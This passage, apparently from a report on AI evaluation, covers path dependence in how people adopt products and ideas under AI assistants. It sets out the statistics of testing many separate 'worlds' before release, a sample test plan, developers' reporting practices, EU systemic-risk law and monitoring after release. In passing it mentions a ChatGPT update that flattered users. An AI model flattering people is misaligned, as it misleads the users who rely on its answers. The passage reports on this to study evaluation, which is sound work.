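Neither study has adoption data that could show feedback between projects. Twist and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which models trained on their own code offer less and less variety, but they do not measure it. Their closest figures are counts of GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects, and starring a library doesn't mean adopting it. Catal and colleagues say they did not measure real cases of lock-in.

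To detect the cycle, researchers would need to show that developers who use a model adopt the libraries it usually recommends at a higher rate than similar developers who don't use it, and that the code they write makes the next model recommend those libraries more often. A library's rising market share would not be enough, since libraries also become popular because they are good.

### A narrower range of information than web search

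Feedback would do more harm if models gave people little variety to begin with. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety in answers from 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop. They then split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

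If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, their measure of diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

D is the effective number of different claims. It equals 4 when four claims are equally common, but only about 2.6 when one claim makes up 70% of the total and three others make up 10% each.

Every model gave less varied information than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an average score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied, and the method probably understates the difference. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but by the paper's figures it was about 16% less varied.

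This comparison is about what a whole population could find. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who would otherwise have read one page may well learn more from a chatbot.

Newer models generally gave more varied information than older ones in every family except Qwen. This is evidence against the idea that each generation of models must be narrower than the last. It doesn't contradict the WildChat results, since Wright and colleagues measured models' answers to fixed questions and Qiu and colleagues measured what people typed. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any that Wright and colleagues studied and may have narrowed or closed the gap with search.

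Giving the models web pages to draw on raised their average score from about 940 to 1,600. The gain was larger for topics from some countries, including the United States, where the search results were more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. For five of the eight other countries the researchers compared, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language.

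Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of web pages could disappear if AI-written text takes over the web. That would be a feedback loop between models and their sources, but the study doesn't test whether it is happening. It found a leaning that all users share, which would be much the same in every world.

### How much luck remains when data are plentiful

Perhaps these records are of so little use for studying path dependence because they contain too little information. Social media provides a test, because researchers can watch millions of posts succeed or fail. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people would share a link on Twitter, using 852 million tweets and details of the content, the people who posted it and their past success.

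The best model explained 42% of the variation in how many times tweets were shared, or 48% for tweets with complete information. Content alone explained less than 5%. A user's average number of past retweets predicted sharing almost as well as all the information combined.

The other half of the variation isn't necessarily luck, because the researchers may have lacked some useful information. So they simulated a network of 7 million users, where they could start the same post from the same user 1,000 times. Any differences between these repeats come from inherent unpredictability.

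When all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could explain about 93% of the variation in how far posts spread. When contagiousness varied by just 15%, the figure fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how contagious each post was. This is probably because the most contagious posts sometimes spread very far and sometimes hardly at all. Small errors in estimating a post's contagiousness reduced accuracy further.

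These limits come from a simple model of spreading, and a more realistic model might give different numbers. But they make it plausible that a good part of the unexplained half was luck. In the later essay *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts still listed the limits of prediction among the things researchers needed to understand better.

Many other studies have tried the easier task of predicting a post's final popularity after watching it for a while. For instance, *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) tries to predict whether a post that has reached a certain number of people will reach twice as many. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley, in *Predictability of Popularity*, found that forecasts based on early adopters were accurate for music, books, photos and web links, and that the same methods worked across sites.

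Some of this improvement is just bookkeeping, because nobody has to forecast the shares that have already happened. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) gives a formula for the long-run uncertainty as a fraction of the expected total:

Σ√((1/E)(1 − n/E)).

Here n is the number of shares so far, E is the expected final number, and Σ is a constant that depends on how posts spread. Once half of the expected shares have happened, the uncertainty is 29% lower than for a new post with the same expected total, and once 90% have happened, it is 68% lower.

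Someone looking for path dependence needs to know whether a post's early success came from quality or luck, while a forecaster doesn't. Twitter's forecasters could also learn from hundreds of millions of earlier tweets, whereas a company that releases an assistant to a whole society can observe only one such release.

### When history supplies a comparison

Records can be evidence of path dependence if an accident gives similar groups different early experiences and the groups then return to the same conditions. Any lasting gap between them must then come from those early experiences.

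Suppose an outage cuts off a shopping assistant for a month in the north of a country but not in the south. Product C had 20% of sales in both regions. Without the assistant, northern buyers choose C more often, and its share there rises to 30% by the end of the month. A year after the assistant returns, researchers compare the regions again. If C is back to about 20% in the north, the process has corrected itself. If it is still at 30%, or has risen to 45%, the outage has had a lasting effect.

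Staggered launches can work in the same way. If one region gets an assistant six months before another, the early difference in sales shows the effect of having the assistant. For studying path dependence, it is more useful to compare sales later, when both regions have had the same version for a long time. Regions that temporarily received different versions allow the same comparison.

WildChat contains two opportunities of this kind. The website usually switched to a new GPT version after OpenAI released it. If users' diversity started to fall on the day of the switch rather than the day of the release, publicity about the new version would be a less likely cause. GPT-4 was also missing from the site's records for about four months in 2023. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for this gap in their analysis of active users, but researchers could also study it directly by checking whether people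 who lost access went on to differ from similar people who had only ever used GPT-3.5.

But companies rarely choose launch dates at random. They may start where they expect the most customers, and regulators may delay a launch where people are already worried about AI. So a region that got the assistant early could have ended up different anyway. Reviews also cross borders, which would make the regions more alike and hide some of the effect. A developer could avoid the first problem by randomizing the launch order, as in the community trials described earlier. Outside researchers have fewer options, but Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers.

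Regions also come to differ for ordinary reasons, such as a new shop or a local advertising campaign. A ten-point gap between the north and the south a year after an outage would be weak evidence that the outage caused it if similar regions often differ by that much without an outage.

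## How many test worlds a safety claim needs

Researchers need more than two populations to find out how often two similar ones drift ten points apart by chance. A developer running test worlds before release has the same problem, and adding people to its existing worlds won't solve it.

### Counting worlds instead of people

Suppose a developer tests a review-reading assistant in eight worlds of 720 people each, the size of the influence worlds in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, and the vacuum cleaner with the bad battery doesn't become the bestseller in any of them. Each world has only one bestseller, however many people buy from it, so the test contains eight observations of that outcome. The developer can therefore only put the risk of the bad vacuum cleaner becoming the bestseller in a given world below 31%. If the 5,760 participants had instead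 been patients taking a new drug, and none had reacted badly, the upper limit on the risk to each patient would be about 0.05%, roughly 600 times lower.

Medical researchers face this problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. According to *Optimal study designs for cluster randomised trials*, they use this design when one person's outcome depends on other people's, as with infectious diseases. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) advise adding groups instead of enlarging them where there is a choice.

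Meeting the usual 5% significance threshold takes at least eight groups, four with the treatment and four without. There are 70 ways to divide eight groups into two fours, so if the treatment has no effect, the chance that all four groups on one side do better than all four on the other is 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three groups on each side, the chance is 2 in 20, or 10%, which is too high even if each group contains a million people.

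### When no test world goes badly

Let q be the chance that a world goes badly. The chance that W separate worlds all go well is (1 − q)^W. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/W).

| Worlds, none of them bad | Upper bound on the chance of a bad world | People, at 720 per world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 720 |
| 8 | 31% | 5,760 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 20,880 |
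| 59 | just under 5% | 42,480 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 215,280 |

If 31% of all possible worlds were bad, a developer who tested eight would still find all of them good about 5% of the time. Eight good results therefore make a higher share implausible, but they are little evidence against a lower one. For example, an outcome that occurs in one world in ten would be absent from all eight about 43% of the time, because 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

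In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) use the same formula to plan small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson consider this enough to justify a larger trial, but warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

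The bound is approximately 3/W when there are more than about 30 observations. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long. A developer who runs 299 test worlds without ever checking which product is winning will find no bad worlds, even if there are some.

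Music Lab's participants received free songs instead of money. At $8 per person, the figure in Salganik and Watts's hypothetical cost estimate, 299 worlds would cost a developer about $1.7 million. A large AI company could afford that, but the test is also hard to pass. If a fairly safe assistant has a 1% chance of producing a bad world, at least one of 59 worlds will go badly 45% of the time, and the assistant will fail.

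A test plan can allow for some bad worlds. Allowing one raises the number of worlds needed to keep the bound below 5% from 59 to 93. The developer has to choose this allowance before the test. If it plans 59 worlds, sees one go badly, and only then adds 34 more, an assistant with a 5% chance of a bad world passes 7.5% of the time instead of just under 5%.

Splitting the question in two can greatly reduce the number of people a test needs. Suppose the bad product can win only if it leads after the first 100 buyers. The developer runs 100 short worlds of 100 people each, and the bad product leads in ten of them, so the chance of an early lead is at most about 16%. The developer then starts 29 full-size worlds with the bad product already ahead. The lead disappears in all of them, so the chance that an early lead lasts is at most 9.8%. The chance that the bad product takes an early lead and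 keeps it is therefore at most 1.6%.

This takes about 31,000 people. Getting the same bound from ordinary worlds would take over 100,000, even at the 90% confidence that the two steps together guarantee. The smaller number depends on the assumption about the first 100 buyers. If the bad product can also win after trailing among those buyers, the bound is wrong.

### How poorly eight worlds measure spread

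The developer may want to know how much worlds differ, as well as how often they go badly. A common measure of spread is the standard deviation. HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a statistics workbook, gives a 95% range for its true value, assuming that outcomes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If s is the standard deviation measured in W worlds, the range runs from

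s × √((W − 1)/χ²₁) to s × √((W − 1)/χ²₂),

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are the upper and lower values from a standard table. For eight worlds these are 16.01 and 1.69, so the true standard deviation may lie anywhere between 0.66 and 2.04 times the measured one. With 30 worlds the range is 0.80 to 1.34. Getting within about 10% takes nearly 200.

*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) gives the download counts for the first song on its list, "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky. In the eight influence worlds of the first Music Lab experiment, people downloaded it 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 times. The average is 23 and the standard deviation is 11, but with only eight worlds, the true standard deviation could be anything from 7 to 22. If people had chosen independently, it would have been about 5. Eight worlds are therefore enough to suggest that social influence made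 this song's success less predictable, but not enough to tell whether the effect was small or large.

Predicting the next world is even harder. A table in *Reference Tables* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the multiple of s needed to cover 95% of worlds with 95% confidence. For eight worlds it is 3.73, which gives this song a range of minus 18 to 65 downloads. A song can't have negative downloads, so the normal distribution doesn't fit well here.

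It fits much worse if there is a tipping point. Suppose the bad product ends up with about 2% of the market in nine worlds out of ten and 88% in the tenth. The true standard deviation is about 26 percentage points. But 43% of the time, all eight test worlds finish near 2%, and the measured standard deviation is perhaps one point. The formula would then put the true value between 0.7 and 2 points. A developer should plot every world's result before trusting any single measure of spread.

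### Why 28 pairs are not 28 observations

The unpredictability score, U, compares every pair of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, but the sample size is still eight, because eight numbers determine all 28 differences. If the developer knows the difference between the first world and each of the other seven, it can work out the remaining 21 by subtraction.

One unusual world also affects many pairs. The world with 40 downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" belongs to seven of the 28 pairs, and those seven account for 36% of the total difference. If outcomes are normally distributed, the 28 pairs measure the average difference about as precisely as eight unrelated pairs would. Treating them as 28 independent observations understates the margin of error by about half.

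Pooling songs creates the same problem. Hashemi and colleagues had 48 songs in eight worlds for each model and condition. They note that the 384 combinations are not independent observations, because songs in one world share a history and their market shares must add up to 100%. They therefore report correlations from these data without significance tests. When they tested for self-correction, they treated each world as one observation. In Music Lab's first experiment, popularity moved towards independent choices in all eight worlds, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if both directions were equally likely.

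### Comparing spread with and without the assistant

People copy one another even without an assistant, so the assistant may not have caused a large spread between worlds. The developer needs comparison worlds where people read reviews and sales figures for themselves. People who read each other's reviews affect one another, so the developer can't create these worlds by splitting one large group at random, as the Music Lab researchers did with their independent condition.

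With eight worlds of each kind, one measured standard deviation must be at least 2.2 times the other to count as different at the usual 5% level, according to NIST's tables. If the assistant does multiply the standard deviation by 2.2, the test will still miss the difference half the time. With 31 worlds of each kind, the threshold falls to 1.44 times. The test also assumes that outcomes are normally distributed, so it can mislead when there is a tipping point.

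The developer should also decide in advance whether to report a difference or a ratio. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read 12 songs instead of four, U fell slightly in the influence worlds but proportionally more in the independent condition, so the ratio between them rose from 8.6 to 13. Someone could use the same experiment to argue that reading more songs made herding better or worse. For a shop planning its stock, the difference in percentage points probably matters more.

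### What to vary between worlds

If only the users and their histories differ between worlds, the spread in outcomes measures inherent unpredictability for one model with one set of instructions. This is the right design for a claim about the product the developer is about to release.

A claim about future versions needs a different design. Suppose the developer tests six versions of the assistant in ten worlds each, and all 60 worlds go well. For the claim that the next version will also be safe, the developer has six observations, not 60, because the ten worlds with one version share that version's faults. By the zero-failure formula, up to 39% of versions could still produce at least one bad world in ten. This estimate also assumes that the next version resembles the first six as much as they resemble one another, which is doubtful if it uses a new training method.

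A developer that expects to change settings such as temperature after release should also vary them in the test. It needs a new comparison group for each setting, because the setting may change what the model chooses independently. Hashemi and colleagues used a new comparison group each time they changed the temperature or the number of songs.

Retraining is the hardest thing to include. If the developer retrains one model on data from all the worlds, the worlds are no longer separate. Each world needs its own copy of the model, retrained only on the reactions of that world's users. But 720 people produce very little training data. The developer could give their reactions extra weight, but the model might then respond more strongly to early chance events than it would after release.

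### How large and how long each world should be

Part of the difference between worlds comes from the luck of who happens to be in each one, and larger worlds reduce it. The variance between worlds is roughly

τ² + σ²/N,

where N is the number of people in each world, σ² is the variance of one person's choice, and τ² is the part that comes from the world's shared history. For a product with half the market, the second part alone gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 people and 1.9 points with 720. If τ is 3 points, going from 720 people to 10,000 lowers the total only from 3.5 points to 3.0. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* makes the same point about medical trials, where enlarging each group brings only a limited gain in precision.

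Larger worlds let a process run for longer. For the experiment with false download counts, Music Lab's researchers put about 2,000 people into each of three influence worlds, according to Salganik. The same 6,000 people would have filled eight worlds of the earlier size. Using fewer, larger worlds made sense for following a false lead over time, but three worlds give very little information about how much outcomes vary between worlds.

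The history part of the variance can itself change as the population grows, depending on the strength of the feedback. Recall that f(p) is the chance that the next person chooses a product when a share p of earlier people chose it. If f is a straight line with slope a, a product that is ten points more popular gets an extra 10a points from the next buyers. For slopes between 1/2 and 1, the standard deviation between worlds eventually shrinks in proportion to N^−(1−a). Below 1/2, it shrinks as fast as in coin tosses. Between a test world of 720 people and a population of a billion, this makes an enormous difference:

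| Slope of f | Share of the spread that remains with a billion people |
|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 (the Pólya urn) | 100% |

With an S-shaped curve, worlds that settle at different stable points stay apart however large the population is. When the process corrects itself, a short test overstates the eventual spread. Based on the table, a developer who applied the result for 720 people directly to a billion would overstate the spread fourfold if the slope were 0.9 and 34-fold if it were 0.75.

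The developer can try to measure the slope by running worlds of two sizes, but the sizes have to be far apart. If the slope is 0.9, making worlds four times as large reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, and a test with 31 worlds of each size would rarely detect that difference. Making them a hundred times as large reduces it by 37%, which the same test would detect more often than not.

An easier check is to watch how the spread changes within each world. In the song experiment with AI agents, unpredictability generally levelled off or fell as more agents joined. In one Music Lab world, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, which sharply reduced the inequality between songs. According to Salganik and Watts, the effect gradually faded, and the world ended about as unequal as the others. A test that stopped after 50 people would have been misleading about that world.

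The test must also last long enough for the relevant information to arrive. The first two Music Lab experiments ran for 69 and 83 days, which is plenty of time to decide whether a song is good. A test of that length would be too short to reveal that a vacuum cleaner's battery dies after a year, unless the developer finds a way to speed up the reviews.

### Fixing the bad outcome in advance

The zero-failure formula assumes that the developer defined a bad world before seeing the results. A developer who sets the limit afterward can always put it just above the worst result and report no failures. For the same reason, the developer shouldn't measure 20 outcomes and then report only the one that looked best.

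If the developer chose the measure in advance but not the limit, it can report the worst of 59 results and say, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of such worlds would do no worse. But it can't treat that result as acceptable just because it was the worst one. If the bad vacuum cleaner took 45% of the market in the worst world, readers can judge whether 45% is too much.

The definition of a bad outcome should describe the whole world, such as "more than half of recent buyers chose the machine with the bad battery", rather than a single conversation, such as "the assistant gave a wrong answer". It should include a fixed level of harm as well as the distance between worlds, because an error that all users share can make every world equally bad, leaving no difference between them.

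### What simulated worlds can add

With simulated people, a developer can easily run thousands of worlds, which almost removes the sampling error. But the simulation may misrepresent how people behave, and running more worlds doesn't correct that. Suppose 10% of human worlds go badly, but only 0.1% of simulated ones do, because simulated buyers pay more attention to complaints. In 10,000 simulated worlds, the developer would see about ten bad ones and estimate the chance at between 0.05% and 0.2%. A million worlds would bring the estimate closer to 0.1%, which is still too low by a factor of 100.

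Comparing the simulation with eight human worlds would fail to expose the mistake 43% of the time, because all eight would go well. The developer would need 29 human worlds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Validating a simulation's estimate of a rare outcome therefore takes about as many human worlds as testing for the outcome directly. The developer can learn more from each world by also comparing market shares and how they change over time, but a simulation that gets these right might still get the rare cases wrong.

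Salganik and Watts suggested using simulations calibrated on their data to explore, for example, what would happen with 48,000 songs instead of 48. They said researchers would have to test the predictions in new experiments, because people might behave differently under the new conditions. A developer can likewise use simulated worlds to find the settings most likely to cause trouble, then test those settings with people.

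### A test plan for a shopping assistant

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant could lead a town to settle on a bad vacuum cleaner. The developer offers participants three real machines, A, B and C, under invented brand names. A laboratory has already found that A's battery usually fails within a year, while B and C are sound. Each participant chooses one machine, sees how it performed in the laboratory, writes a review, and earns a bonus if the machine lasted.

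In a real market, the first complaints about the battery would arrive a year late. The site therefore publishes each person's first impressions immediately, but adds the battery result only after another 300 people have chosen. Without this delay, the test would make self-correction look faster than it is.

The developer writes down the definition of a bad world before it starts: A takes more than half of the last 200 purchases out of 720. It uses recent purchases because the running total would respond too slowly. It then randomly assigns people to three groups as they arrive:

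| Group | Worlds | People |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads reviews and sales from its own world | 59 | 42,480 |
| No assistant, and people read the reviews and sales themselves | 31 | 22,320 |
| The assistant sees no reviews or sales, and neither do people | 1, split at random | 1,440 |

All three groups run at the same time, because the mix of people taking part can change. In the first Music Lab experiment, 36% of participants were female, compared with 74% in the second, which began the day the first ended. Salganik and Watts think this was because the two experiments drew most of their participants from different parts of the same website.

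The test needs 66,240 people and would cost about $530,000 at $8 each, before bonuses. The developer first runs 1,000 simulated worlds to look for faults in the design, such as market shares that are still changing quickly after 720 purchases. The developer doesn't count these simulated worlds towards the result.

If none of the 59 worlds goes badly, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such worlds would. This claim covers only worlds in which 720 people like these choose between these three machines with this version of the assistant. If one world goes badly, the bound rises to 7.8% and the assistant fails the test. If most worlds go badly, the third group helps to explain why. If the assistant recommends A even without reviews, it has a shared leaning towards A. Otherwise, it is probably amplifying early chance events.

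The second group shows whether the assistant makes things better or worse than ordinary reviews do. The standard deviation of A's share of the last 200 purchases would count as larger with the assistant only if it were about 1.4 times the figure without it. If three of the 31 worlds without an assistant went badly and none of the 59 with it did, the assistant might well be protecting buyers, because all three would fall in the smaller group by chance only 4% of the time.

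Showing that the chance of a bad world is below 1% would take another 240 worlds. A clean result would also not cover a city of a million people unless the developer had evidence about how A's share changes as the population grows. It would not rule out harms outside the definition, such as every household in a town depending on the maker of B for spare parts. The developer would have to run the worlds again if it later retrained the assistant on users' reactions or told the assistant to name one product instead of three.

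## What can be claimed before release

If none of 59 test worlds goes badly, a developer can make one narrow statement about one version of a shopping assistant. Someone who calls an AI system safe usually means something broader, which could be any of these claims:

| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answers | The assistant recommends the machine with the bad battery in fewer than 1% of conversations | A sample of its answers |
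| Individual users | Buyers who use it get longer-lasting machines than buyers who don't | A randomised trial |
| How often a society goes wrong | The bad machine takes over in fewer than 5% of towns | Many separate worlds |
| Limits on the outcome | The bad machine never gets more than 40% of the market | Separate worlds, or a design that enforces the limit |
| The actual future | Machine B will lead the market in two years | Nothing available before release, if people influence one another strongly |

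### Answers and individual users

Claims about the assistant's answers are the easiest to support. If the assistant never recommends the bad machine in 299 randomly chosen conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1% of conversations like them. To make the same claim about towns, the developer would have to test 299 whole worlds.

The developer has to test the complete product as well as the model inside it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary support chatbot at a company. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate program classifies the case as a crisis. The model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and a moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report. A test of the model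 alone might find nothing wrong with that reply.

Even a test of the complete product applies only to the information it had that day, such as the reviews then available.

A claim about individual users needs a trial that compares people with and without the system. Researchers call many of these trials human uplift studies, because they measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants. Seven aimed at least partly to test whether AI could help someone cause serious harm.

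Patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, but in these trials anyone in the control group with internet access can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises test scores by 10 points and 30% of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's average rises by 3 points, so the trial measures a benefit of only 7. If the trial measures how much AI helps people build a weapon, this error makes the system look safer than it is.

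The system may also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. Users change too, and someone with six months of practice may get much more out of a model than a beginner. Paskov and colleagues didn't pool the trials' results, so their review shows how such trials can go wrong but not how much AI helps people. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

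The interviewees also reported that people often treat the results as evidence about future or system-wide effects, although the trials measured individuals at one point in time. Even a perfect trial of this kind would, like an A/B test, leave out most of the effects people have on one another.

### Odds, limits and forecasts

Results from separate worlds are the most direct evidence that a bad aggregate outcome is rare, subject to the limits on sample size and simulation described in the previous section.

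A developer who can't predict the outcome may still be able to rule out some outcomes. In Music Lab, the best songs rarely did badly, even though nobody could have predicted the winner. Test worlds support such limits only with some probability, but a product's design can sometimes enforce them. If at least 60% of buyers follow the assistant and it never recommends A, A's market share can't exceed 40%, however much the other buyers copy one another. If the assistant also recommends C to a randomly chosen 30% of its followers, C gets at least about 18% of the market.

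These limits hold only if the developer already knows that A is bad and enough people keep following the advice. If only 30% follow it, A could reach 70%. Guaranteeing C a share also means some buyers get C when B would have suited them slightly better.

More testing eventually stops improving a forecast of the actual future. Suppose a developer could run a million perfect copies of a town in which everyone buys the most-reviewed of three equally good machines. Each machine would win in about a third of the copies. The developer would know the odds almost exactly, but would still have about a two-in-three chance of naming the wrong winner for the real town. Similarly, the best single forecast for the final share of red balls in a Pólya urn is 50%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points on average.

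Forecasting is easier when influence is weak, as with a fixed model whose users ignore one another. It also gets easier once a process has started, as it did after the first ten answers in the first experiment by Macy and colleagues. A developer can therefore learn things soon after release that no test could have revealed beforehand.

### What developers report now

Developers publish little about the social effects of their models, even effects that are much easier to measure than path dependence. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outside evaluators. They looked for seven topics:

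- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

The researchers scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and its context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, and a study devoted to bias will naturally give more detail about bias than a general release report. But developers' reporting also became worse in some areas, such as environmental impact, where it fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023.

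The scores measure detail, not the quality of an evaluation. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. The survey therefore can't show how many developers measure aggregate effects. It covers models released up to the third quarter of 2025, so practice may have changed since.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A test with dozens of separate worlds would probably meet none of these conditions today.

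Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, similarly argue that most evaluation covers only a system's immediate outputs and misses changes in people's daily lives and work, as well as broader effects that build up over time. In their example, a school worries that teachers and students will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into something observable, such as how often people defer decisions to the chatbot. They then test for it in realistic conditions and continue to monitor it after release. The school is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

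### What European law requires

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two European Union laws that require companies to assess systemic risk but approach it differently.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk by three main conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
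- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.

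A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must identify a model's systemic risks before release, estimate how likely and severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, providers must reduce the risks and assess them again. The code lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the factors that make a risk systemic, and both are common in path-dependent processes. However, the specific risks it names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

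An assistant that recommends the most-reviewed product would probably not pose a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, even if a whole country followed its advice, because a very simple program could make the same recommendations. Hacker and colleagues similarly object that less advanced models can also cause systemic harm. They add that the definition's reference to the EU market fits poorly with harms that aren't economic. They propose judging systemic risk by the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex interactions make it hard to predict.

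The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to this. It covers online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of capability. These services must assess risks from their design and operation, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. A vacuum-cleaner market whose outcome depends on luck would probably still fall outside these categories. But an assistant that led most of its users to the same news source could threaten media pluralism, which the DSA names.

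On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, and note that it is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations that don't search the web. Approved outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, which could help them look for feedback between users.

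The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information and asked those with the most advanced models extra questions about systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

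Companies have no established method for showing that an effect on society is unlikely. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says that assessing systemic risk must go beyond testing a model's capabilities, and that the available safety benchmarks are still in development.

### Claims with conditions attached

A developer who can't forecast what will happen can still commit to how it will respond. For the shopping assistant, it might claim, "If A reaches 40% of recent purchases, or complaints about batteries reach twice the usual rate, the assistant will stop using sales figures within a day and will warn buyers about A."

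The developer can test this promise before release by including the monitoring and the response in its test worlds. Finding no failures in 59 such worlds would support the same 5% bound as before, provided the developer responds as promised. An assistant that would otherwise have failed may pass with this safeguard.

Users can do some of the monitoring. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which people report problems, an organisation looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns lead to action, such as restoring the previous version. As far as they know, no public system of this kind for AI is in mainstream use.

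Dai and colleagues compare two reporting systems in other fields. The US vaccine-reporting system VAERS is used to find side effects that people report unusually often. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of VAERS reports then helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. In contrast, the US consumer-finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from its complaint database, although academics have found worrying trends in it.

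Without such a system, developers may hear mainly about problems that go viral. Complaints about the flattering ChatGPT update spread quickly because the fault was obvious and often funny. Dai and colleagues contrast these complaints with Reddit posts about people who developed delusions over weeks of using ChatGPT. Those problems were harder to fix by restoring an old version, and OpenAI made no comparable public response to the posts.

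User reports also can't reveal harm that no individual experiences. If a whole town buys the same good machine, nobody has a reason to complain, although the town now depends on one manufacturer. The manufacturer would need sales data to notice this. An AI developer could also look for patterns in conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that sorts chats with its model Claude by similarity.

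Testing before release and monitoring afterwards can be used together. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce such risks. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The survey collected expert opinions and did not measure how well each method works.

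### When a response comes too late

Monitoring is of little use if the harm locks in before anyone notices it. The bad battery fails after a year, and by then most of the town may own one. Complaints would come too late, but a developer might be able to act in time by watching for any battery that takes an early lead.

In the earlier example of Arthur's model, lock-in begins when one technology leads by 11 adopters. If the developer acts when the lead reaches six, lock-in is still 85 adopters away on average, though it could come after as few as five. Acting this early will sometimes be unnecessary, because many early leads disappear by themselves. The developer can use its test worlds to see how often a lead of a given size lasts, and use that to decide how large a lead should trigger action. Acting early works only if the harm has an early sign that the developer knows to look for.

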